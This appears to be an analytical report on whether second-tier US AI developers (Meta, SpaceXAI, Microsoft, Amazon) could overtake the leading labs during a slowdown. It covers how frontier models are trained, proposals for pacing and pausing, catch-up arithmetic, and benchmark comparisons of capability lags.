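# Whether Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft or Amazon could take the lead in AI if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind slowed

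## The leading labs, the second-tier developers and how a frontier model is made

A handful of companies train the AI models that set the *frontier*, the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the *leading labs*. Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon are huge US businesses that also train large models, but they have mostly trailed the leading labs, so they are *second-tier developers* in AI. In September 2026 the heads of the leading labs publicly endorsed a slower pace of development. Anyone weighing such a slowdown needs to know whether a second-tier developer could push the frontier forward instead.

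### The three leading labs

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded the company in 2015, and Brockman is now its president. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably marks the start of AGI. The current version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol, a cheaper model, for everyday work.

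Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, started it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Its main public model is Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026.

Google DeepMind is the AI arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and makes the Gemini models. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run it since August 2026, when co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The strongest Gemini model is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu announced on October 28 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model for coding and analysis, followed three weeks later.

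### The four second-tier developers

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Alexandr Wang heads its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which launched the Muse Wonder model on October 12, 2026. Only subscribers to Meta's coding product can use Muse Wonder Full, a more capable version, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026).

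SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Musk founded it as xAI, and the rocket company SpaceX bought it in 2026. It took its present name that July. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* notes that many people rank it fourth, behind the leading labs. Its models are called Grok. Grok 4.6 came out on August 12, 2026, and Musk then promised a larger Grok 4.7, expected around September 12 according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

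Microsoft sells Windows, office software and cloud computing, and for years it built its AI products mainly on OpenAI's models. It also has its own models, called MAI, some of which do narrow jobs such as transcription. Ali Farhadi leads the Superintelligence team, which is building larger ones. In an interview with Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*, he described the long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

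Amazon is a retailer that also rents out computing on a very large scale through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, which Matt Garman runs. For most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main role in AI has been hosting other companies' work, above all Anthropic's (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). In early December 2026, it unveiled Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long, multi-step tasks.

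### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large file of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, which determine the model's output for any given input. Ergo has 1.1 trillion of them. Training adjusts the parameters in tiny steps until the outputs are good.

The work starts with chips and the data centres that hold them. Training needs tens of thousands of specialised processors, mostly from the chip company Nvidia, with fast links between them so that they can work on one model together. SpaceXAI and its partner Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Quartz (2026). Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. This stage is expensive and slow. Amazon forecasts capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, including its AI data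 centres. A site can take years to get from a plan and a power contract to working machines. A training run takes up time on the chips, which can then be used for later models.

People measure that use as *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the software works out how to correct that prediction.

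Suppose a model has 1.5 trillion parameters and uses all of them on every token. It would reach 10^26 operations after about 11 trillion tokens, roughly the text of 80 million books. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the same text costs them far less compute.)

10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second without stopping, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. A top-end Nvidia chip manages very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so one chip would need about 3,200 years, and 30,000 chips would need about five and a half weeks.

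Researchers first run small experiments to avoid spending those weeks on a design that doesn't work. They might change the mix of data, the internal layout of the model, or how far the parameters move at each step. They train each design at several small sizes, plot the model's error against the compute used, and extend the curve to the size they want. The curve is usually close to a power law, with error proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is a small number. In early published measurements on language models, b was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the error by only about 11 percent. A better method can lower the whole curve, so the lab gets the same result with less compute.

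Small experiments use compute, and a lab may run a great many of them for each idea that survives, but they depend most on staff. Many changes help a small model and do nothing for a large one, and it takes experience to guess which are worth testing. Companies poach researchers with this experience from each other. Nolan reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

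The next stage is *pre-training*. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, computer code and other data. To predict text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Pre-training requires an enormous block of compute and as much good data as the company can find. The run lasts weeks or months, while a fairly small team watches for faults and restarts it from a saved copy when the hardware fails.

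Engineers call the result a *base model*. It can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may just produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Grok 4.5 was built on V9, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), V9 was about three times the size of the model then in everyday use for Grok on the social network X. The company gave V9 supplementary training on data from Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion.

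*Post-training* covers the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks by itself. It usually has two parts, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes both for Grok 4.6. Engineers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample prompts paired with ready-made answers. SpaceXAI used the older Grok 4.5 to improve this step, with a focus on science and programming. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Coding tasks are easier to score than legal memos because a computer can check whether the finished code runs.

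Raw text matters less at this stage than in pre-training, but tasks with reliable scoring matter a lot, and somebody has to build them. Compute still matters because a model may write thousands of words or work for hours on one attempt before it gets a score. The hardware can be more varied. Amazon says it post-trained Ergo on a mix of chips that included its own Trainium.

Testing overlaps with all this. Staff measure what the model can do, look for ways it could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon, and try to get around its safeguards. They also use it for real work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before release, the company's engineers used the models for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and the models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can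 check, in 30 hours. Musk announced on June 28 that Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, while reinforcement learning was still improving it. Testing uses little compute compared with training, but it takes skilled staff and days or weeks.

Releases can come quickly. Musk first disclosed V9 in late May 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the public release of Grok 4.5 on July 8, about six weeks later. Grok 4.6 followed after another five weeks. Releases can also run late. In August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was well past its June launch target. The six weeks exclude most of the work on V9 and all of the work on the data centre, so the gap between two releases is a bad guide to how long it takes to make a model from scratch.

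Release can come in steps. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and opened it to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Anthropic sells a single underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. In both cases the company keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers pay by the token. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Processing each token takes compute, so a popular model continues to occupy chips that the company might prefer to use for training the next one.

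The alternative is *open weights*, where the company publishes the trained parameters and anyone may download and run them. Amazon did this with Ergo and Meta with a model named Muse Glimmer. Customers can then retrain the model for their own purposes and build it into their products. According to Herrera, people in the industry commonly see open models as less secure, and the usual complaint about closed ones is that they cost more and are harder to customise. Once others have copied the weights, the company can't withdraw the model as it could a closed one.

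### Rivals that do business with each other

These companies compete, but they also rent to, buy from and invest in one another, mostly because no firm has everything it needs in the right amounts at the right time. One may finish a data centre before it can use all the chips, while another has more customers than its machines can serve. Renting then suits both, even if they sell competing models. Investing gives a company a share of the profits if another company's model is more successful.

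SpaceX, for example, is both Anthropic's rival and its supplier. SpaceXAI's Grok competes directly with Claude, yet in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX share-listing document that Willison (2026) quotes. A supplier of computing power may also invest in a potential rival. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to co-found Discovery Loop, a firm that aims to automate machine-learning research, Alphabet became a founding investor and agreed to supply the computing power. If Discovery Loop succeeds, it may well end up competing with Google DeepMind.

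## What it would mean for the leaders to slow and for another firm to take the lead

People who doubt that a slowdown would work often say that another company would take over. A slowdown could be a three-month delay in a product launch or a legal ban on training. Meta or Amazon would gain very little from the first but might gain a lot from the second. "Take over" is just as vague, since a company can sell the best coding model in the world and still be behind on most other things.

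### Ways of slowing down

A *pause* is a full stop to training more capable models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the government orders companies to stop improving their models, including the ones they keep for internal use. One way to enforce this would be to make companies use all their compute to run existing models for customers, which would let them keep selling AI.

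*Pacing* means deliberately slowing AI improvement without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that prompted September's endorsements, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines pacing more mechanically, as running AI research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

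*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the ways to slow a lab into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit, such as a cap on compute for research, slows a lab by an amount that nobody knows exactly in advance. A safety gate stops a lab until it meets some standard, then lets it resume at full speed. A speed limit sets the rate of progress directly, but enforcing it requires someone to measure progress well enough.

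A delayed release is much weaker than any of these. The lab finishes a model, keeps it from the public and continues to use it internally, perhaps to help build the next one, so it still makes plenty of progress that customers don't see. A lab may also pause some internal work while delaying a release. In August 2026 OpenAI did both with its Astra model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

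If OpenAI stopped alone, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be in front. Second-tier developers such as Amazon would become important only if all three leading labs slowed at about the same time. That's hard to arrange because, as Amodei points out, some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

All seven companies are American, so Congress could pass a law holding the followers to the same speed as the leaders, and then no follower would gain on them. But the effect would depend a lot on how the law was drafted. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level get built. Under a rule like that, a company below the specified level could move at full speed until it reached that level and would then have to wait with everyone else, so it could catch up with the leaders but not pass them.

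*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for labs to adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Because these limits would be voluntary, a company that had made no such promise could exceed them.

### What counts as a lead

A lead in public models is the easiest kind to check, because anyone can buy access and run tests. But the labs have better models than the ones they sell. Charts that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on a measure of overall capability. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November.

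In the strict sense, a second-tier developer takes the lead only when its best model is more capable overall than the best model at any leading lab, counting unreleased models. A company that beats everything on the market may therefore still be behind. Outsiders usually can't tell when a developer has taken the lead in this sense.

One could also define the leader as the company improving fastest. Speed of improvement matters in the long run, but it can make a company that is catching up look stronger than it is. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes going from a ground-up rebuild to "pushing the frontier" in fourteen months. That's very fast, but for most of that progress, other companies had already shown what was possible.

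It is hard to tell from outside how fast the leaders are moving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some public measures: how much of the research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. These are useful, but they don't show how much the models improved in the last month.

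A company can also lead in one field, as Meta claims to do in personal and professional agents with Muse Wonder. A lead in coding would probably matter more than most, since AI companies use coding models to build their next models. But a company can score well in a few fields by training hard on the kinds of task that popular tests measure, a problem Meta acknowledges. It compared Muse Wonder Full with the older Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it hadn't targeted in post-training. The new model did better than the old one's trend would have predicted, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. Meta's models are therefore getting broader, but the comparison is only with an earlier Meta model, so it doesn't show that they are as broad as Claude or GPT.

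### The argument in five premises

The argument that another firm would take the lead goes like this:

1. At least one follower is close behind the leading labs.
2. It can advance the frontier, and not only copy what others have done.
3. It has the compute.
4. It has the research depth, the legal rights and the data. (*Research depth* is the ability to find new methods and make them work at scale.)
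5. It would go on while the leading labs slowed.

If all five conditions are true of the same follower, and the slowdown lasts long enough, that company takes the lead. Chips at one firm and brilliant researchers at another won't produce a frontier model unless the two firms merge or strike a deal.

If no follower is close, the conclusion still holds, but a follower would take the lead later. The leading labs could slow for a while without losing their position, but during a permanent pause any follower that kept advancing would eventually pass them.

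If the follower can only copy, it reaches the leaders' level and stops there. More companies would then have frontier models, which may be dangerous in its own right, but the frontier wouldn't move. The slowdown would have worked for someone who wants more time before the next level of capability arrives.

A follower without enough compute has to build data centres or persuade someone to rent it chips. The slowdown would last until it did, and the chips' owners would have considerable influence over how long that took.

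Lack of research depth has much the same effect as being able only to copy, and the two premises overlap considerably. The difference is that a company could, in principle, fix a shortage of researchers by hiring. If a company lacks the rights to technology its model depends on, a contract or a court could block it, however good its staff are. A company with too little data would probably build a model that is ahead in some fields and behind in others.

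Finally, a firm might be able to take the lead but choose not to. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both sounded comfortable with others leading. If only this attitude holds a follower back, the slowdown lasts only until the company changes its mind, which it can do much faster than it can build a data centre.

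Even if each company is unlikely to take the lead, it may still be likely that one of them would. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the argument's five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true of a given firm, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true of that firm is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If the four firms' chances were independent, the probability that all five premises are true of at least one firm would be about 80 percent. The chances aren't really independent, since something that stops Microsoft may well stop Amazon too, so the probability in this example would be somewhere between 33 and 80 percent.

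### How long it would take to draw level

A bit of arithmetic helps here. Measure capability in months of progress at the leaders' old speed. The follower starts L months behind. During the slowdown, the leaders move at a fraction s of their old speed and the follower moves at f, measured on the same scale. Each month the leaders gain s and the follower gains f, so the gap shrinks by f − s. The time to draw level is

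T = L / (f − s)

as long as f is greater than s. If it isn't, the follower never gets there.

The numbers below are illustrative, not forecasts or measured lags. The last column adds three months to the gap, in case the leaders have an unreleased model that far ahead of their public ones.

| Leaders' speed (s) | Follower's speed (f) | Months to draw level, L = 6 | Months to draw level, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
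| 0 (pause) | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0 (pause) | 0.5 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.5 (pacing) | 0.75 | 24 | 36 |
| any | no greater than s | never | never |

(The extra three months are only right if the follower has no unreleased model of its own. If it has one, some of the difference cancels out.)

Pacing could plausibly slow a company's research to about half speed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 64 to 19 percent of its compute, a reduction of more than two thirds. Research speed would fall by less than that, because doubling the compute doesn't double the speed. In a comparison of US and Chinese labs, Parrack guesses that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed. If the same relationship holds in reverse, the company in the example would still do research at a little over half its old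 speed.

The catch-up time is very sensitive to f − s. With L at 6 and s at 0.5, a follower at full speed draws level in 12 months, but one at 0.6 needs 60. So two people could agree on how far behind Meta is and still disagree by years about when it would catch up. The length of the slowdown also matters. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.75, a six-month slowdown closes only a month and a half of the gap.

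The formula treats f as constant, but f may well fall once the follower has nobody left to copy. Months are also an unreliable measure of the gap. Amodei thinks progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If he's right, the most recent months contain more progress than earlier ones, and a follower with weaker models could find the last part of the gap the hardest to close.

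The formula also leaves out what happens when the slowdown ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves an *overhang*, progress that companies could make but haven't yet. If a lab stops training stronger base models while its researchers keep finding better methods, the unused methods pile up. A rival might steal them, or the lab might use them all at once when the limit is lifted and jump most of the way back to its old trend. A follower that caught up during the slowdown could then quickly fall behind again.

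### Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Meta as hard cases

Whether Microsoft leads if its best model rests on OpenAI's technology depends on what Microsoft could do if OpenAI stopped. If it can only resell OpenAI's models, its progress would stop when OpenAI's did. If it could legally use OpenAI's work to train a better model, a pause at OpenAI wouldn't hold back the technology, and it would be fair to call Microsoft the leader for the purposes of a slowdown. I think the sensible test is whether a company can make the next improvement without further help from a lab that has slowed.

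Microsoft has been getting closer to passing that test. In June, Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) reported that a rewritten agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. In October Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that a new base model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the training compute. This is according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story.

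Even if Suleyman is right, Microsoft isn't in the lead, because GPT-6 Astra had come out in September and GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's best model. The comparison also used private information about OpenAI's models, so it is hard for anyone else to repeat. It measured how well base models predict patterns in data, which, as Kaplan notes, leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

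SpaceXAI is hard to classify for a different reason. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counts it among "the four biggest AI labs", alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a company can own enormous data centres while its models trail. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, was also one of the four leaders in Berkowitz's article who endorsed a slower pace on September 12. His endorsement bears on whether SpaceXAI would go on alone, but neither it nor the company's size puts Grok at the frontier, so SpaceXAI still belongs in the second tier.

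Meta has the best case for taking the lead. At the launch of Muse Wonder in October, Alexandr Wang told Fried that these were "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world". Within a day, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gave this claim some outside support, reporting that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

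On that index, Meta was ahead of OpenAI's public model and two points below the top score. Meta would have qualified as a "leading lab" if the term only meant having one of the best public models that week. But one index on one day is weak evidence of general capability, and it excludes the models that Anthropic had not released. All three leading labs also released new models over roughly the next five weeks. Meta's record before October still puts it in the second tier, though that label is more open to dispute for Meta than for the other three firms.

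## How far behind the four firms are, by measurement

A *capability lag* is the time between a leading lab reaching some level of capability and another developer reaching it. The usual way to estimate it is to find the first model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that scored at least as well on a test as the follower's model, and count the months between the two release dates.

Meta's Muse Spark, released on April 8, 2026, scored 154.57 on an index run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 154.72 on December 11, 2025, 118 days earlier, so Muse Spark was 3.9 months behind OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came close in November 2025, with 153.43, but Google did not reach Muse Spark's level until February 2026, so Muse Spark was 1.6 months behind Google.

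The data are too uncertain to justify the decimals. Epoch's confidence interval for Muse Spark's score runs from 151.11 to 162.37. Meta was 4.6 months behind if the true score is at the bottom of that range, and ahead of everything the leading labs had released if it is at the top.

### How the scores work

Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in October on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter of the current version. In AA-Briefcase, worth 15 percent, a model works on a simulated business project with thousands of files and produces finished documents. In Terminal-Bench Science, also worth 15 percent, it does scientific tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the results are graded pass or fail automatically.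 HLE-Diamond, worth 10 percent, consists of 1,000 hard exam questions. Artificial Analysis runs all the models itself under the same conditions, which makes its figures easier to compare than those in a company's launch post.

Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index when they become too easy for models, so a model's score can fall without the model getting worse. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, but Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* page now lists it at 31. The August version, as Artificial Analysis listed it, included older tests such as GPQA Diamond and SciCode. The firm has since dropped both and added harder ones. Even a minor update matters when firms are a point or two apart. Claude Fable 5 rose from 60 in July to 62 in August after grading changes that Artificial Analysis (2026) said raised scores slightly. A lag can therefore be measured only between scores from the same version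 of the index.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works differently. Epoch AI collects the results that exist for each model, from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and estimates the single number that best explains them. It assumes that results on each test follow a logistic curve, which has roughly this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Well above that point the curve flattens, so a much better model scores nearly the same as a slightly better one. Epoch fits these values for all models and tests together, so a model's capability score can shift a little when results for other models are added. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5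 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it doesn't score models with fewer than four test results.

METR's *time horizon* is easier to picture. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

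The last two measures can be roughly converted into each other. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. On release, Muse Spark scored 3.3 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, then the highest-scoring model from a leading lab. If that relationship still held, GPT-5.4 Pro's time horizon was about 1.6 times as long as Muse Spark's (2^(3.3/5)). SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released nine days after Muse Spark, was 9 points behind, which implies a ratio of about 3.5.

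### The latest lags

The table below uses the then-current version of Artificial Analysis's index for Meta and SpaceXAI. Microsoft and Amazon published figures for particular kinds of work, so their rows cover only coding.

| Model | Release date (2026) | Measure | Score | First leading-lab model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | October 12 | Artificial Analysis index | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58), September 22 | 0.7 months |
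| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | August 12 | Artificial Analysis index | 61 | Claude Fable 5 (62), June 9 | 2.1 months |
| MAI Code 2 (Microsoft) | November 17 | Microsoft's coding comparison | 96% of Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5, September 22, or an earlier model | at least 1.8 months |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 1 | Amazon's held-out coding tasks | 65.4 | GPT-6 Astra (80.8), September 9, or an earlier model | 2.7 to 6.1 months |

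Meta's Muse Wonder Full tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 56 on the Artificial Analysis index. When Sonnet 5.5 came out, Artificial Analysis ranked it second in an article dated September 28, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which had taken first place on September 22. Unless a change of index version has since reshuffled the order, Opus 5.5 was therefore the first model from a leading lab to reach Meta's level, which puts Meta 20 days behind, counting from September 22 to October 12.

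Three weeks is a very short lag, but it was measured at release, when a follower is closest to the leaders. By December 5, two and a half months had passed since the leading labs reached Muse Wonder Full's level.

SpaceXAI's row is the most out of date. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5 led with 63. It benchmarked the newer Grok 4.7 on September 21, a day before Opus 5.5 took the lead, so SpaceXAI's lag may have grown or shrunk since.

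The Microsoft figure is weaker evidence. Microsoft's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts MAI Code 2 at 98 percent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol and 96 percent of the performance of Opus 5.5. Both comparison models date from September, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days before Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft also reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity test, CyberGymE2E, at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. If that result holds up, it is a real lead, but only in one narrow job. The main selling point of all these Microsoft models is price, and a company that wants a cheap coding model won't necessarily try to build the most capable one it can. Microsoft's lag in general capability could therefore be much longer than 1.8 months.

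### Ergo: three weeks behind or six months

Amazon (2026) published Ergo's results on December 1 alongside those of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from April and May, belong to the previous generation. The first two tests in this selection are Amazon's own, and the company keeps their data out of training.

| Test | Ergo | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
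|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (held out) | 65.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (held out) | 20.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 9.3 | 31.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
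| FrontierML | 24.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 47.3 | 45.6 |

On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo beats both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The only one of the five that did better is Fable 5.2, from November 9, so the lag is about three weeks. (It could be longer, since Amazon left out Google's models.)

On AI SWE, which uses software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo is 15 points behind GPT-6 Astra and 20 behind Opus 5.5, but well ahead of the previous generation. A leading lab must have reached Ergo's level between the releases of Opus 4.8 in late May and GPT-6 Astra in September. If OpenAI progressed at a constant rate between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, it reached that level in mid-June, 5.5 months before Ergo. The same calculation for Terminal-Bench Science gives a lag of about six months. On FrontierSWE v2, Ergo is level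 with Opus 4.8, which was also six months old when Ergo came out.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that DeepSWE no longer separates strong models very well. GPT-5.5 scored 69.2 in Amazon's runs, and Fable 5.2, which came out more than six months later, scored only 6 points higher. A modest amount of training on the right sort of coding task can close much of a gap that small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, ahead of Fable 5.2, but its 58.6 on AI SWE was about 20 points below Fable's score.

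Training on leaked or published answers doesn't fully explain Ergo's scores. Ergo came out slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on office work across simulated business apps. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, on 657 private tasks. Amazon may have trained Ergo on similar work, or Ergo may just be good at it, and either would satisfy customers.

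AI SWE is probably the better guide to general coding ability. Amazon picked the tasks from its own businesses, which should favor Ergo if anything, yet the results it published put Ergo well behind. For a firm trying to take the lead, the most worrying results in the table are for long tasks, science and machine learning, which are roughly the abilities a model would need to help build its successor. On Ultra Long Horizon, Ergo scored less than a third as high as Fable 5.2.

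The choice of tests also affects any overall score. Terminal-Bench Science makes up 15 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Ergo trails GPT-6 Astra on it by 46.6 points. If Artificial Analysis's own runs gave similar results, that deficit would lower Ergo's index score by 7 points relative to Astra's. Ergo's lead on AutomationBench-AA, which counts for 5 percent, would reduce that gap by less than a tenth of a point.

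### Grok 4's month in first place

A second-tier developer has topped the Artificial Analysis index before. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, after giving Artificial Analysis early access. *Test Information Space*, a page of saved links, preserves Artificial Analysis's announcement that Grok 4 scored 73, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on 70. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* also reported that Grok 4 ranked highest.

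It stayed there for about four weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 29 days after Grok 4, and took first place back.

Grok 4 does less well on Epoch's index, where it ties with o3 at 147.10. OpenAI had released o3 on April 16, so by this measure Grok 4 never led and was 2.8 months behind when it launched. But the company had announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and if that version was already as capable as the one it later released, the lag was 6.6 months.

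Short leads are normal now. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year from March 2023, but the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. xAI's slow progress after Grok 4 counts more against it than its short lead. Grok 4.3 Beta, which appeared in April 2026, scored 148.94, less than 2 points above Grok 4. GPT-5 had passed that level in August 2025, so xAI had gone from first place on one index to 8.3 months behind on another.

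Second-tier models have more often overtaken those of one or two leading labs. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index at the start of September 2026, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best entry had fallen to tenth. Gemini 4 Argon returned Google to the top three labs on September 30.

A lab's position on a public index depends a lot on when it last released something, so these rankings can miss progress on unreleased models. Before Google's recovery, the company must have been well into the work on Argon while industry insiders were asking whether it could still catch up.

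### Why the true lags are probably longer

Most of the known errors in these figures make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weights models train harder for the tests than other developers do, so models like Ergo may be further behind the closed models than their scores suggest.

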